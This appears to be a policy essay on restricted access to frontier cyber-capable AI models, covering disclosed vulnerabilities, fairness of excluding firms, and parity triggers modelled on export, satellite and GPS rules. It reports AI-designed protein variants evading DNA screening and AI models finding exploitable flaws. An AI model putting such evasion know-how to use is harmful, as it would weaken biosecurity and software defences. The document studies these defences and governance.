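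Fixes for operating systems take longer to reach users, because several organisations handle each one first. Anthropic reported a flaw in Linux that could let an outsider take over some servers without logging in. Hackaday reports that the kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw scans that appeared to be looking for the flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation.

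### Black October

"Black October" began as a name on online forums for a run of critical flaws and breaches. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that the incidents varied widely and that a newly disclosed flaw doesn't mean anyone has used it. The table lists five of the main cases and the reported exploitation of each. The security company Hacktron collected most of these reports. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

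| What was flawed | Made public | Reported exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Plex, a home media server | 16 October | Plex confirmed attacks; CISA listed the flaws on 20 October |
| Eight keys behind website certificates from the Indian company eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |
| PHP, a programming language used by up to 70 per cent of websites | 21 October | CISA listed the flaws on 26 October; makers of security devices reported attacks |
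| GitLab, a tool for software teams | 21 October | None reported for this flaw; attempts on an earlier one |
| Brotli, a compression tool used in web servers | 21 October | CISA listed the flaw on 27 October; few details are public |

Plex released its fix in early August. Attacks began about a day after a researcher published the details in October, so users had more than two months to install the update.

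The PHP flaws caused the most alarm. OpenAI said that a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol had found one of them and that the security company Wiz had independently found both. OpenAI and its partners then spent two months preparing a response with PHP's maintainers and several governments.

The last day went badly. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of the fix, a video of the flaw came out by accident, and a security company published its own version of the fix six hours early. Government, school and hospital websites in several European countries went offline as a precaution, according to Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software*.

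Evidence of actual attacks came more slowly. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that CISA had seen none as of 21 October. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that his company had seen thousands of attempts before the announcement and millions afterwards. On 23 October the security company CrowdStrike still knew of no successful attack. On 26 October CISA added the flaws to its list and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them (MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*).

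Confirmed attacks reached devices meant to protect networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that Check Point reported attacks on its own security gateways from 30 October, some with destructive tools, and that attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The owner of such a device may not know it contains PHP, and has to get the fix from its maker. Hacktron reports that by 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws and counted 144 of them as fixed. Wiz estimated that nearly half of the affected organisations still had a vulnerable machine a week after disclosure.

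AI's role in finding the PHP flaws is well documented. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but could not make one work. Wiz told Help Net Security (*PHP2Shell*, 2026) that frontier models had made it much easier to turn the flaws into an exploit. The evidence for the other cases is weaker. eMudhra said only that someone had "possibly" found its weak keys with AI, and according to Hindustan Times, AI probably helped to find the GitLab flaw.

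Much less is known about the attackers. According to Hacktron, researchers who examined one group's server found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the PHP exploit. Nobody has shown publicly whether the attackers used an open-weight model, a commercial one or neither. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before disclosure, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details. The attacker may have discovered the flaw independently, or someone may have leaked it during the two months of preparation.

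### Quiet repairs to DNA screening

In biology, a small group used the time before a weakness became public to improve defenses against it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. A Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2025, found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of dangerous proteins that this software did not reliably detect. The researchers began the work in 2023 and helped the software's makers improve it before first describing the weakness publicly in a preprint in December 2024.

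Researchers tested four screening programs on more than 70,000 computer-designed variants of 72 proteins of concern. After being updated, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to work like the originals. The study was entirely computational, so it did not establish which variants would be harmful. Better software also doesn't help if a supplier doesn't screen its orders.

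This case differs from Glasswing in two ways that made success easier. Updating a few screening programs protects a large number of DNA orders, whereas Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 separate projects. The design tools were also already public, so the researchers withheld only their knowledge of a weakness, and nobody lost the use of a tool. But because the tools were public, someone else could have discovered the weakness at any time.

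### Evidence of a window well used

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how well defenders used their time, and the number patched is only somewhat better. When an open model ends the head start, an independent laboratory could test this more directly. It could run the model on the version of a program from the day the restriction began, then check which of the flaws it finds are still present on people's machines. Suppose it finds 100 serious flaws in that version, the maintainers have repaired 80, and 60 per cent of machines have the repairs. Defenders have then removed 48 per cent of the exposure (0.8 × 0.6).

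The laboratory would also need to test similar programs whose makers had no early access, because some repairs would have happened anyway. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The results for hospitals should also be separate from those for home computers, because quick updates to millions of browsers could hide slow updates to the systems where a break-in would do the most harm.

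Attackers use very few of the flaws that companies repair. By October, Microsoft had repaired more than 4,000 flaws that year, while CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited ones, according to an analysis that Hackaday cites. A low repair rate would therefore matter less if defenders had fixed the flaws that attackers went on to use. Anthropic's ledger could help show whether they did, because it dates each finding and will eventually identify it. If attackers exploit a flaw that had been in the ledger for months, the head start was long enough to find the flaw, but defenders did not finish repairing it.

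## Whether a short exclusion is unjust

Under the argument for delay, an inequality is excusable if it is brief and leaves the excluded better off. A restriction can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, GLM-5.3 cut short part of the public's exclusion from Mythos Preview, whether or not the public had benefited from the restriction by then.

Temkin (2001) argues in *Inequality* that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In his example, a child who gets one piece of candy while another gets two will immediately call it unfair. By this standard, a competent company excluded because the developer had no time to vet it has a complaint, while a company that lost access because its staff misused a model does not.

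Temkin also thinks that complaints about inequality belong to individuals, not to groups. A hospital or a company has no life that could go well or badly, so anyone who applies a theory of equality to an excluded organisation has to ask how its owners, staff, customers or patients fare.

### Equality over whole lives

Most philosophers who write about equality compare whole lives. Thomas Nagel, for example, took equality to concern how a person's life can be expected to go from birth to death, rather than what the person has at a given moment. Suppose an excluded firm gets a model six months after its rival. Over ten years, it lacks the model for 5 per cent of the time. Six months is less than 1 per cent of its owner's sixty-year adult life.

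Everyday cases support this view. A city that gives free bus passes to people over 65 treats a 20-year-old worse than her grandmother, but few people call this unjust, because the 20-year-old will get a pass in her turn. *Justice Across Ages* (Bidadanure, 2023) explains that nobody can tell whether a difference between two people today is unfair without looking at a longer period, because the difference may result from their own earlier choices, or one of them may be compensated later.

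The bus pass is fair because people take turns, but an excluded firm that gets access in October never gets six months in which its rival goes without. Later access stops the gap in experience from growing but does not close it, just as splitting the cleaning equally from July does not repay a flatmate who did all of it until June. Bidadanure thinks that when an unfair difference comes from bad luck, later compensation will usually be justified. On the whole-lives view, then, a developer that imposes a single short exclusion owes the excluded firm a small amount of compensation.

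A developer owes more to the people it excludes if the same people have to wait every time. If it releases a more capable model every six months and withholds each one from them for six months, they will be one model behind for as long as this continues. Over ten years, each exclusion would take up only 5 per cent of the time, but together they would cover all of it. A firm that Anthropic has excluded from every restricted model since April has little reason to be reassured that each wait is short.

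Temkin's main objection to the whole-lives view uses a story about two equally faithful servants of God. For 40 years one enjoys every blessing while the other lives in misery, and then they change places for another 40. Their lives are equally good overall, but Temkin doesn't think this would adequately answer the servant who suffered first. He says the same of a caste system in which everyone belongs to each caste in turn.

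Going six months without a code-scanning tool is far less bad than 40 years of misery. Someone can agree with Temkin's judgement about the servants and still think that an exclusion is much easier to excuse when it is short.

### Equality at each time

In 1989 the philosopher Dennis McKerlie questioned the focus on whole lives and considered comparing the parts of people's lives that happen at the same time. On this view, if a firm lacks a model in July that its rival has, getting the model in October neither justifies nor reduces the inequality between them in July.

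*Moral Equality and Age Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2023) gives the best example for this view, an imaginary city taken from Bidadanure's book on justice between age groups. Young people there live in lovely, affluent homes, and old people live in miserable, overcrowded ones. The old had the good homes when they were young, and the young will end up in the bad ones, so everyone's life is equally good overall. Many people still find the city objectionable.

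The main difficulty for the each-time view is deciding how long a "time" is. Jecker (2023) reports that Bidadanure considers such comparisons arbitrary, because whether two people count as equal depends on which stretch of time one chooses. Suppose one firm gets a model at the start of April and another gets it at the start of October. If we compare them quarter by quarter, only the first firm has access for two quarters, and then they are equal. Over the calendar year, the first has nine months of access and the second has three. Over the ten years from April, the first has 120 months and the second has 114. A defender of the each-time view needs a reason to prefer one of these comparisons, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

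Bidadanure therefore rejects the each-time view as an account of who should have what, although she shares the unease about the city. She thinks people's shares of benefits and burdens should be fair over whole lives, but that people should relate to one another as equals at every moment. In a reply to her critic Devon Cass, she sees nothing wrong with one flatmate doing all the cleaning at the moment if the two divide the chores evenly over time. But if one flatmate arbitrarily governed or exploited the other, changing places every year would not make it acceptable. She thinks people must also have basic liberties such as free speech at every moment, because nobody can relate to others as an equal without them.

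Going without an AI tool for six months looks more like the cleaning than the loss of free speech. The exclusion becomes more serious if it puts some people under the power of others or marks them as inferior. Vetting doesn't have to do either. Bidadanure points out that she can treat people as lacking her expertise without treating them as social inferiors, and a developer can likewise tell a firm that it hasn't vetted the firm yet. The US government's June order against access by foreign nationals is harder to defend on these grounds, because nationality is poor evidence of whether someone would attack anyone.

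Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that all such objections are about equality. If two people can each shoot the other at any moment, their situation is clearly bad, but neither is the other's superior. Bidadanure replies that this is not domination, which she defines as requiring a hierarchy. Lippert-Rasmussen's point fits the shutdown that followed the June order. No customer had an advantage over the others, but all depended on decisions they could not influence. They can object to that dependence without comparing themselves to anyone.

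### When the advantage outlasts the exclusion

Both views become harder to apply when early access gives a firm a lasting benefit. Some goods are worth more to their owners when fewer other people have them. A degree, for example, helps a job applicant more when few other applicants have one. Philosophers call these positional goods, a term from the economist Fred Hirsch. Most now follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 definition, under which a positional good's value to its owner depends on the owner's place in its distribution. According to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Brighouse and Swift's main examples are education, legal representation and political influence.

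A good can also be positional in one use and not in another, as Harry Brighouse noted in *More on Positional Goods* (2004). Claude Mythos Preview is an example. If a company uses it to fix a flaw in its own product, the fix protects the company's users whether or not competitors have fixed similar flaws. But if the company uses the model to build better products more cheaply, much of the benefit depends on competitors not being able to do the same.

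Even security can be partly positional. A burglar who finds an alarm on one house may try the house next door. Similarly, when an admitted bank secures its own systems, attackers who don't need a particular victim may turn to banks the developer left out. Repairs to shared programs don't have this effect.

In an illustrative example, two firms each have 1,000 customers, but only one has access to a restricted model. For six months, that firm's customer numbers grow 2 per cent a month while its rival's stay the same. When access opens to both, the first firm has 1,000 × 1.02⁶ customers, or about 1,126, which is 12.6 per cent more than its rival.

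If both firms then grow at the same rate, the lead stays at 12.6 per cent but the gap in customers widens. After two more years of growth at 2 per cent a month, the first firm has about 1,811 customers and the second about 1,608, so the gap has grown from 126 to 203. To catch up, the second firm would have to grow about 1 per cent a month faster than the first for a full year, and it has no obvious way to do this now that both have the same tool.

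On these numbers, the exclusion is harder to justify under the whole-lives view. The excluded firm went without the model for only 5 per cent of ten years, but it may have fewer customers than its rivals for nearly all of that time, and its owners and staff may earn less throughout. Under the each-time view, the firm also still has a complaint after access opens. A developer that defends a restriction as short therefore has to show that the advantage it creates is short too. That might be true where customers can switch supplier in an afternoon, but it is unlikely where they sign contracts for several years.

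Admission may also become a mark of status. Tyssedal mentions that Cass applies Brighouse and Swift's idea to social status. A customer who can't judge the work of two security firms may prefer the one that a leading developer trusts. This status would lose much of its value if every firm had it, so firms already admitted have a reason to want the developer to admit others slowly.

### Admitting a few or denying everyone

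If it is unfair to admit some and exclude others, a developer could remove the unfairness by admitting nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised what he called the levelling-down objection to theories that would count this as an improvement. He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if sighted people went blind, even though this would do nothing for those already blind.

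Egalitarians usually answer that equality is only one value among several. Temkin imagines a scarcity in which an equal division would leave everyone dead and an unequal one would let some people live. He still thinks the inequality is very bad, but he accepts that removing it would do too much harm. Parfit (2012) found this kind of answer inadequate. He thought we should reject a moral theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

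Suppose a developer can vet only 20 out of 100 hospitals before attackers catch up. If it turns all 100 away, the inequality disappears, but patients at 20 hospitals are less safe and nobody else is any safer. Even someone who thinks equality gives the developer a reason to do this should think the reason is very weak. The other 80 hospitals have a good claim to help, but that doesn't entitle them to have the developer withhold it from the first 20.

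The objection is weaker when goods are positional. Brighouse and Swift argue that if a good is positional, reducing what the best-placed people have can make others better off in absolute terms. Freiman (2014) explains in *Priority and Position* that even people who care only about how well off each individual is, not about equality, would then have a reason to equalise shares. An excluded start-up could gain if the developer also turned its rival away.

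Tyssedal thinks Brighouse and Swift claim too much. He imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but the ranking doesn't change, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers have to choose in some other way, and there are still only three jobs. He concludes that levelling down need not help anyone who was behind.

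The same is true of firms that compete for a fixed number of contracts. Denying the model to all of them creates no new contracts, and customers might choose the largest firm anyway. But a start-up that loses a contract only because its rival had early access suffers a definite loss that the developer could have prevented. Brighouse and Swift also appeal to the value of fair competition. Like a runner whose rival gets a head start, a firm can object to the unfair advantage without proving that it would have won.

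The table compares how well off two companies might be under four policies. The numbers are again illustrative and cover both security and income.

| Policy | Admitted company | Excluded company |
|---|---|---|
| Deny both | 50 | 50 |
| Release to everyone, including attackers | 55 | 55 |
| Admit one, which repairs shared software | 80 | 60 |
| Admit one, which also takes the other's customers | 80 | 45 |

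In the third row, the excluded company does better than under either equal policy, so only someone who gave equality very great weight would prefer to deny access to both companies. In the fourth row, the excluded company loses because the other gains, and its owners can reasonably object even if the total is higher. The justice of a restriction can therefore depend more on whether a partner may use the model for ordinary commercial work than on whether the restriction lasts three months or six.

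Someone who looks only at the worst-off party will approve of the third row, but this standard may be too permissive. Temkin points out that a principle of making the worst off as well off as possible permits enormous inequalities for the sake of tiny improvements. If the admitted company rose to 500 and the excluded one from 55 to 55.1, someone applying the principle would still favour admitting only one. Most people would ask whether the developer could have shared a little more of the gain.

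Widening access gradually can increase inequality before reducing it. Temkin notes that a society in which half the people are better off may be more unequal than one in which only a few are. If a developer admits one firm out of 100, there are 99 pairs of firms in which one has access and the other doesn't. If it admits 50, there are 2,500 such pairs. The number then falls to zero as the rest gain access. Temkin doesn't conclude that anyone should oppose helping more people, and a developer shouldn't draw that conclusion either. But the developer can't defend every expansion as a step towards equality. Until most firms have access, it can better argue that each expansion makes more people safer.

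### What developers owe the people they exclude

A person who bears a risk without the tool for reducing it has claims that don't depend on any theory of equality, and one of them comes from the restriction programme. When a partner repairs a program that a clinic also uses, the partner and the developer help create the extra danger the clinic faces during the patch gap. They therefore owe the clinic some protection, such as early warning, an easily installed update, or temporary measures it can take before updating.

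The developer also owes excluded firms its reasons. Without them, a firm can't tell whether the developer applied its own standard fairly. A firm whose code matters as much as a partner's can use the developer's stated criteria to argue for admission. A shortage of staff to vet applicants is also a legitimate reason for exclusion, but it gets weaker over the months because the developer has had time to hire more.

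Explaining an exclusion is of little use to the people excluded unless they can also apply for access. If others are likely to match the capability in five months, a four-month review leaves a successful applicant only one month of access before they do. A fair procedure therefore needs a deadline for the developer to answer applications, as well as an end date for the restriction. It also needs some way to appeal. An applicant who meets all of OpenAI's requirements for Daybreak and still doesn't get in should at least learn why.

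A developer that left some competent firms out of one restricted model could compensate them by admitting them first to the next. The firms would then take turns waiting, which would be more like the flatmates' chores. If the firms that waited protect fewer people than those that went first, this would reduce early protection, so the developer might rotate only among partners of similar importance. Subsidised access, which OpenAI has promised to some organisations, can also provide partial compensation, but neither measure helps a firm that has closed or a patient who has died.

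### A maintainer, a hospital and a start-up

The table applies these views to three parties that a developer might exclude for six months: a volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source program, a hospital in a poor country, and a start-up that competes with an admitted firm.

| View or question | Maintainer | Hospital | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality over whole lives | Small complaint | Small for most patients, very large for any who die | Large if the rival keeps its lead |
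| Equality at each time | Complaint until admitted | Complaint until admitted, though access might help little | Complaint that may continue after access opens |
| Extra weight for the worst off | Some | Most | Least |
| Would denying everyone help? | It would mean fewer reports but leave the flaws | No | Possibly |

The maintainer's loss is mostly time. Anthropic's models find flaws in his program, and he has to write the fixes in the evenings without the model that found them. Over his whole life this is a small burden, and money or access could make up for it. But he also has a complaint about his relationship with the developer, and Bidadanure's view helps to explain it. A company he doesn't work for sets the deadline for his unpaid work. He is free to ignore the deadline, but then his users will suffer. Access to the model would speed up the work without giving him any say over the schedule.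 It would help more if he could limit how many reports arrive at once.

Whether the hospital's exclusion is unjust depends on whose life we consider. Most of its patients will never notice that it lacked a model for six months. But if attackers shut down its systems and a patient dies as a result, that patient has no later years in which the disadvantage could even out. Even someone who accepts the whole-lives view could not answer the patient's family by saying that the exclusion lasted only 5 per cent of a decade.

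The hospital's poverty makes the inequality worse. Temkin compares a person who has 1,000 units when someone else has 2,000 with a person who has 1,000,000 when someone else has 1,001,000. The gap is 1,000 units in both cases, but the first person is only half as well off as the person above them, while the second is 99.9 per cent as well off. A shortfall in security that a large bank could absorb may leave a hospital with one technician almost defenceless.

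Yet if nobody at the hospital can run the model or act on what it finds, equal access would not help its patients. The developer owes the hospital protection more than access to the model, and could provide that protection through, for example, the contractors that maintain the hospital's equipment.

The start-up's founders are probably comfortable, so a person who gives extra weight to the worst off will put them last. But they could use the model immediately, and their rival's lead may outlast the restriction by years. That lead is an inequality on both the each-time view and the whole-lives view, because it exists at each moment and adds up over a lifetime. The developer could avoid most of the harm by admitting competing firms at the same time, or by limiting the admitted firm to defensive work.

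If the developer can't vet the start-up in time, it could make the rival wait as well. This is the only one of the three cases in which denying everyone might help the party left out. But suppose the rival is a security contractor that protects the hospital. Making it wait would be fairer to the start-up but more dangerous for the patients. The patients have the stronger claim, because they could lose far more than the start-up, which risks losing customers. The developer should admit the contractor, and it owes the start-up an early place in the next programme.

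## Ending a restriction when others reach parity

A developer could promise to end or reconsider its restriction once people can get the capability elsewhere without restriction, instead of guessing when a rival will catch up. This condition is a parity trigger. US officials have applied the idea to exports, satellite images and, less formally, the GPS signal. In at least one case, they kept a restriction for years after good substitutes had appeared.

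### Foreign availability in export law

An American company that needs a national security licence to sell a product abroad can ask the Commerce Department to drop the requirement on the grounds that foreign suppliers already sell the same thing. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, officials must find that the competing product is available to buyers in the destination country, comes from a non-US source, is comparable in quality, and exists in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Catalogues, sales receipts and independent laboratory comparisons count as evidence.

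An open-weight model would easily pass the quantity test, because one published set of weights can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it, whereas one foreign machine at a trade fair doesn't defeat an export control. For sales to friendly countries, officials ordinarily ignore a foreign product if buyers need an equivalent security licence to get it. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Cyber wouldn't justify Anthropic opening Mythos to the public, because OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers.

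Once the bureau accepts that there is enough evidence to begin, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide, or 90 days if the request came from one of the government's technical advisory committees. If the Secretary finds that the product is available, the control ends unless the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more. During that time the government has to negotiate with the source country to stop the sales, and if the talks fail, the control ends.

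These periods are far too long for AI. If the process had started when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, a decision might have come in late December, and an override could have extended the restriction to mid-2028. The negotiations would also have been pointless, because no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The procedure looks neglected, because the text in force in May 2026 still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004, among the "controlled countries". The text also exempts certain encryption products from mandatory review, although software that anyone can copy is the closest thing it covers to model weights.

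### Satellite pictures

US officials compare each American private imaging satellite system with the market before they license it. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020), a US federal regulation, sets out three tiers. A system belongs in Tier 1 if a company outside the US licensing system, usually a foreign one, already offers substantially the same data. It belongs in Tier 2 if only other American licence-holders do, and in Tier 3 if nobody does. "Substantially the same" means that a customer could substitute one product for the other. When foreign companies catch up, officials move the system to a lower tier, and its owner no longer has to meet the conditions that applied only to the higher one.

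Tier 3 systems can also face temporary conditions written for each system. These last at most a year, and officials can extend them twice, for a year each time. After three years, only a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can keep them in place. The rule therefore combines a parity trigger with a time limit, so temporary conditions can expire even if no competitor has matched the company's system.

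The time limit mattered most in July 2023, when the first three years ran out. The government removed 39 temporary conditions, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). The Secretary of Defense kept a small number, which he must justify again every year. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping the rest. The radar company Umbra then published a 16-centimetre resolution image. Defense Daily reports that Umbra called it the sharpest commercial satellite image ever released. If Umbra was right, no competitor had caught up, and the company would have waited much longer if the restriction could end only at parity.

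The licensing agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), publishes a list of the best foreign systems so that companies can see what counts as parity. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) puts 74 licences in Tier 1, one in Tier 2 and 22 in Tier 3. For radar, NOAA treats two systems as comparable if they are within 25 per cent of each other on a measure of information per square metre. It counts only satellites whose images people can readily buy. India's Cartosat-3 takes sharper pictures than any satellite in the list's main category, but NOAA left it out because access was "very constrained".

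### Twenty-two years at two metres

A 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman amendment, barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel sharper than those already on the market. In 1998 officials set the limit at 2 metres, meaning each pixel covers a square of ground 2 metres across. They reviewed the limit in 2018 and kept it.

Two years later NOAA checked the market again, as Brothers (2020) describes in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*. Twelve companies in eight foreign countries were operating satellites that could take sharper images than the limit allowed. NOAA contacted 16 operators and resellers, and five confirmed that they sold such images of Israel. It obtained 12 sample images and had each one independently analysed twice. The sharpest had a resolution of 0.4 metres, and NOAA made that the new limit in its July 2020 *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S.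 Satellite Imagery*.

An image at 0.4 metres has 25 points in the area that one point used to cover. Foreign satellites can hardly have improved that much in two years, so the old limit was probably out of date well before 2018. Resellers in the United States needed no licence to sell foreign pictures of Israel at any resolution. The limit restrained American satellite companies and the people who relied on their images, including archaeologists at the University of Oxford who monitor heritage sites across the region and found the pictures on Google Earth too blurred for much of their research. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR (2023) that even the United States had no such limit protecting it.

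Officials didn't have to review the limit on a fixed schedule or act by a deadline when a company wanted it changed. In its 2020 notice, NOAA promised routine reviews and invited the public to send evidence of sharper images, but it set no deadline for responding.

### The GPS signal

In March 1990 the US military began deliberately making the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped that September to support the Gulf War and resumed in July 1991, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*.

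Civilians soon had other ways to get an accurate position. The National Research Council pointed out in *The Global Positioning System* (1995) that Russia did not degrade the civilian signal of its own system, GLONASS. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were also building networks that broadcast corrections to GPS. The council expected these networks to give users better accuracy than undegraded GPS within one to three years. It recommended that the military stop degrading the civilian GPS signal at once but keep the ability to resume for three years.

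The congressional *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, reproduced by the oceanographic group UNOLS, included a ban on the degradation from May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan that included other ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* announced that the degradation would end within a decade, after the armed forces had time to prepare, and that the President would review it every year from 2000.

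President Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals at the first annual review, five years after the council's advice but six years before his own deadline. Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the military could now deny the signal in a single region when it needed to. Memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) show that his defence secretary thought the degradation had "minimal military utility". His advisers also hoped that a better free signal would discourage Europe from building its own system, Galileo. An AI developer may have a similar commercial reason to drop a restriction, regardless of the restriction's effect on safety.

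Clinton told the Pentagon to keep the ability to degrade the GPS signal again. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without that feature, according to its page *Selective Availability*. It therefore had seven years to observe open access before making the change permanent.

### Competitor clauses in developers' own policies

When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

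Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism. Its conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The company has a financial reason to decide that it has met the conditions, because safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

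The framework also measures biological capability against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than those tools did. A dangerous model therefore keeps its rating when other dangerous models appear, and OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response only by openly using the competitor clause.

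In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement since, so the competitor clause is probably still in force.

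Anthropic's equivalent concerns whether to build a model at all. In February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A close competitor is thus a reason for Anthropic to keep developing a model, but this doesn't settle who should be allowed to use it.

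### Choices in designing a trigger

A restriction that ends at parity needs to name a specific task, because open models match different skills at different times. If it covers "cyber capability" in general, the developer can argue that others haven't reached parity as long as its model is better at any cyber task. When export officials lift a control on a product because of foreign competition, they also lift it from similar products that are less capable, but not from more capable ones. A developer could likewise lift the restriction on the skill that others have matched and keep the rest restricted.

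The test for parity should compare rivals' models with the restricted model as it was when the restriction began. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on some tests, but not to its successor, Mythos 5. A developer allowed to compare rivals with its newest model can put off parity indefinitely by improving that model. An independent party therefore has to test the original model at the start and keep the results, since the developer may later retire that model.

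Availability depends on price and hardware as well as permission. A downloadable model that needs a million dollars' worth of hardware is available to a state but not to a careless person with a laptop. A competitor's hosted service can also count as available if anyone can buy it without vetting. If the competitor later withdraws it, the developer should be free to restore its restriction, just as export officials can restore a control when the foreign source disappears.

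Parity could lead to full public access, to wider vetting, or only to a duty to justify the restriction again. Weaker evidence of parity should lead to milder consequences.

### A sample clause

The following clause is for a restriction on one skill. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 25 per cent margin, which comes from NOAA's rule for radar.

1. This restriction covers building working exploits for flaws in widely used software.
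2. Before it begins, an independent certifier tests the restricted model on at least two sets of unpublished tasks. Another model reaches parity if its success rate on every set is at least 75 per cent of the restricted model's.
3. The other model counts only if anyone can download it or buy its use without vetting, and if each success costs no more than $2,000 in computing.
4. Anyone may submit evidence of parity. The certifier publishes its decision within 30 days. If it misses that deadline, the developer must act as if the certifier had found parity.
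5. Within 14 days of a finding of parity, the developer offers this skill to every organisation whose identity it can verify. If the other model passes on some sets but not all, the developer instead publishes its reasons for continuing the restriction.
6. Within 90 days of a finding of parity, the developer offers the skill to the public as a hosted service. The certifier may allow one delay of 90 days if the developer shows that defenders need it.
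7. At every stage the developer looks for misuse and closes the accounts of people who abuse the model. It never has to publish the weights.

The next table applies the clause to GLM-5.3 as if the certifier had run Anthropic's two published tests and somebody had submitted evidence on 28 August, about when the weights appeared.

| Question | GLM-5.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone use it from 14 August? | Subscribers only, with the most sensitive functions planned for vetted users | No |
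| Could anyone use it from about 28 August? | Free download | Yes |
| Cost of a success | About $1,000 for a Firefox exploit | Passes |
| First test | 50 successes against 56, or 89 per cent | Passes |
| Second test | 4 per cent against 6 per cent, or 67 per cent | Fails |
| Decision due | 27 September | Partial parity |
| Consequence | Anthropic publishes its reasons by 11 October | Restriction continues |

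One more solved task would have changed the result. GLM-5.3 solved four of the 100 tasks on the second test, and a fifth would have raised its success rate to 83 per cent of Mythos Preview's. Anthropic would then have had until 11 October to admit every organisation it could identify, and until 26 December to admit the public unless the certifier allowed a delay. In fact, it opened new tiers on 6 October, but mainly to security teams and others with a defensive role.

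Nobody should settle a matter of this importance on so few attempts. Suppose the certifier wants to tell a model that truly equals the restricted one from a model that is only at the 75 per cent line. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing the weaker model and a 20 per cent chance of failing the equal one, the number of attempts each model needs is roughly

**6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

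where *p*₁ is the restricted model's success rate and *p*₂ is three-quarters of it. With a success rate of 6 per cent, each model needs about 2,700 attempts. With a rate of 50 per cent, about 190 are enough. The certifier should therefore choose tasks that the restricted model solves about half the time, even though the hardest tasks make more impressive headlines.

The 30-day deadline seems achievable. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights appeared.

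### The least careful developer sets the date

A rule that ends a restriction once another developer reaches parity gives a great deal of power to whichever developer is most ready to release a model. A company could even release one to get its competitors to drop their restrictions.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor only partly solves this. Suppose its safeguards stop 90 per cent of attacks, a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 40 per cent, and OpenAI decides to stay 10 points ahead. OpenAI can then weaken its safeguards until they stop only 50 per cent of attacks without breaking its promise. If another company releases a model whose safeguards stop 20 per cent, OpenAI can keep its promise while lowering its own rate to 30 per cent.

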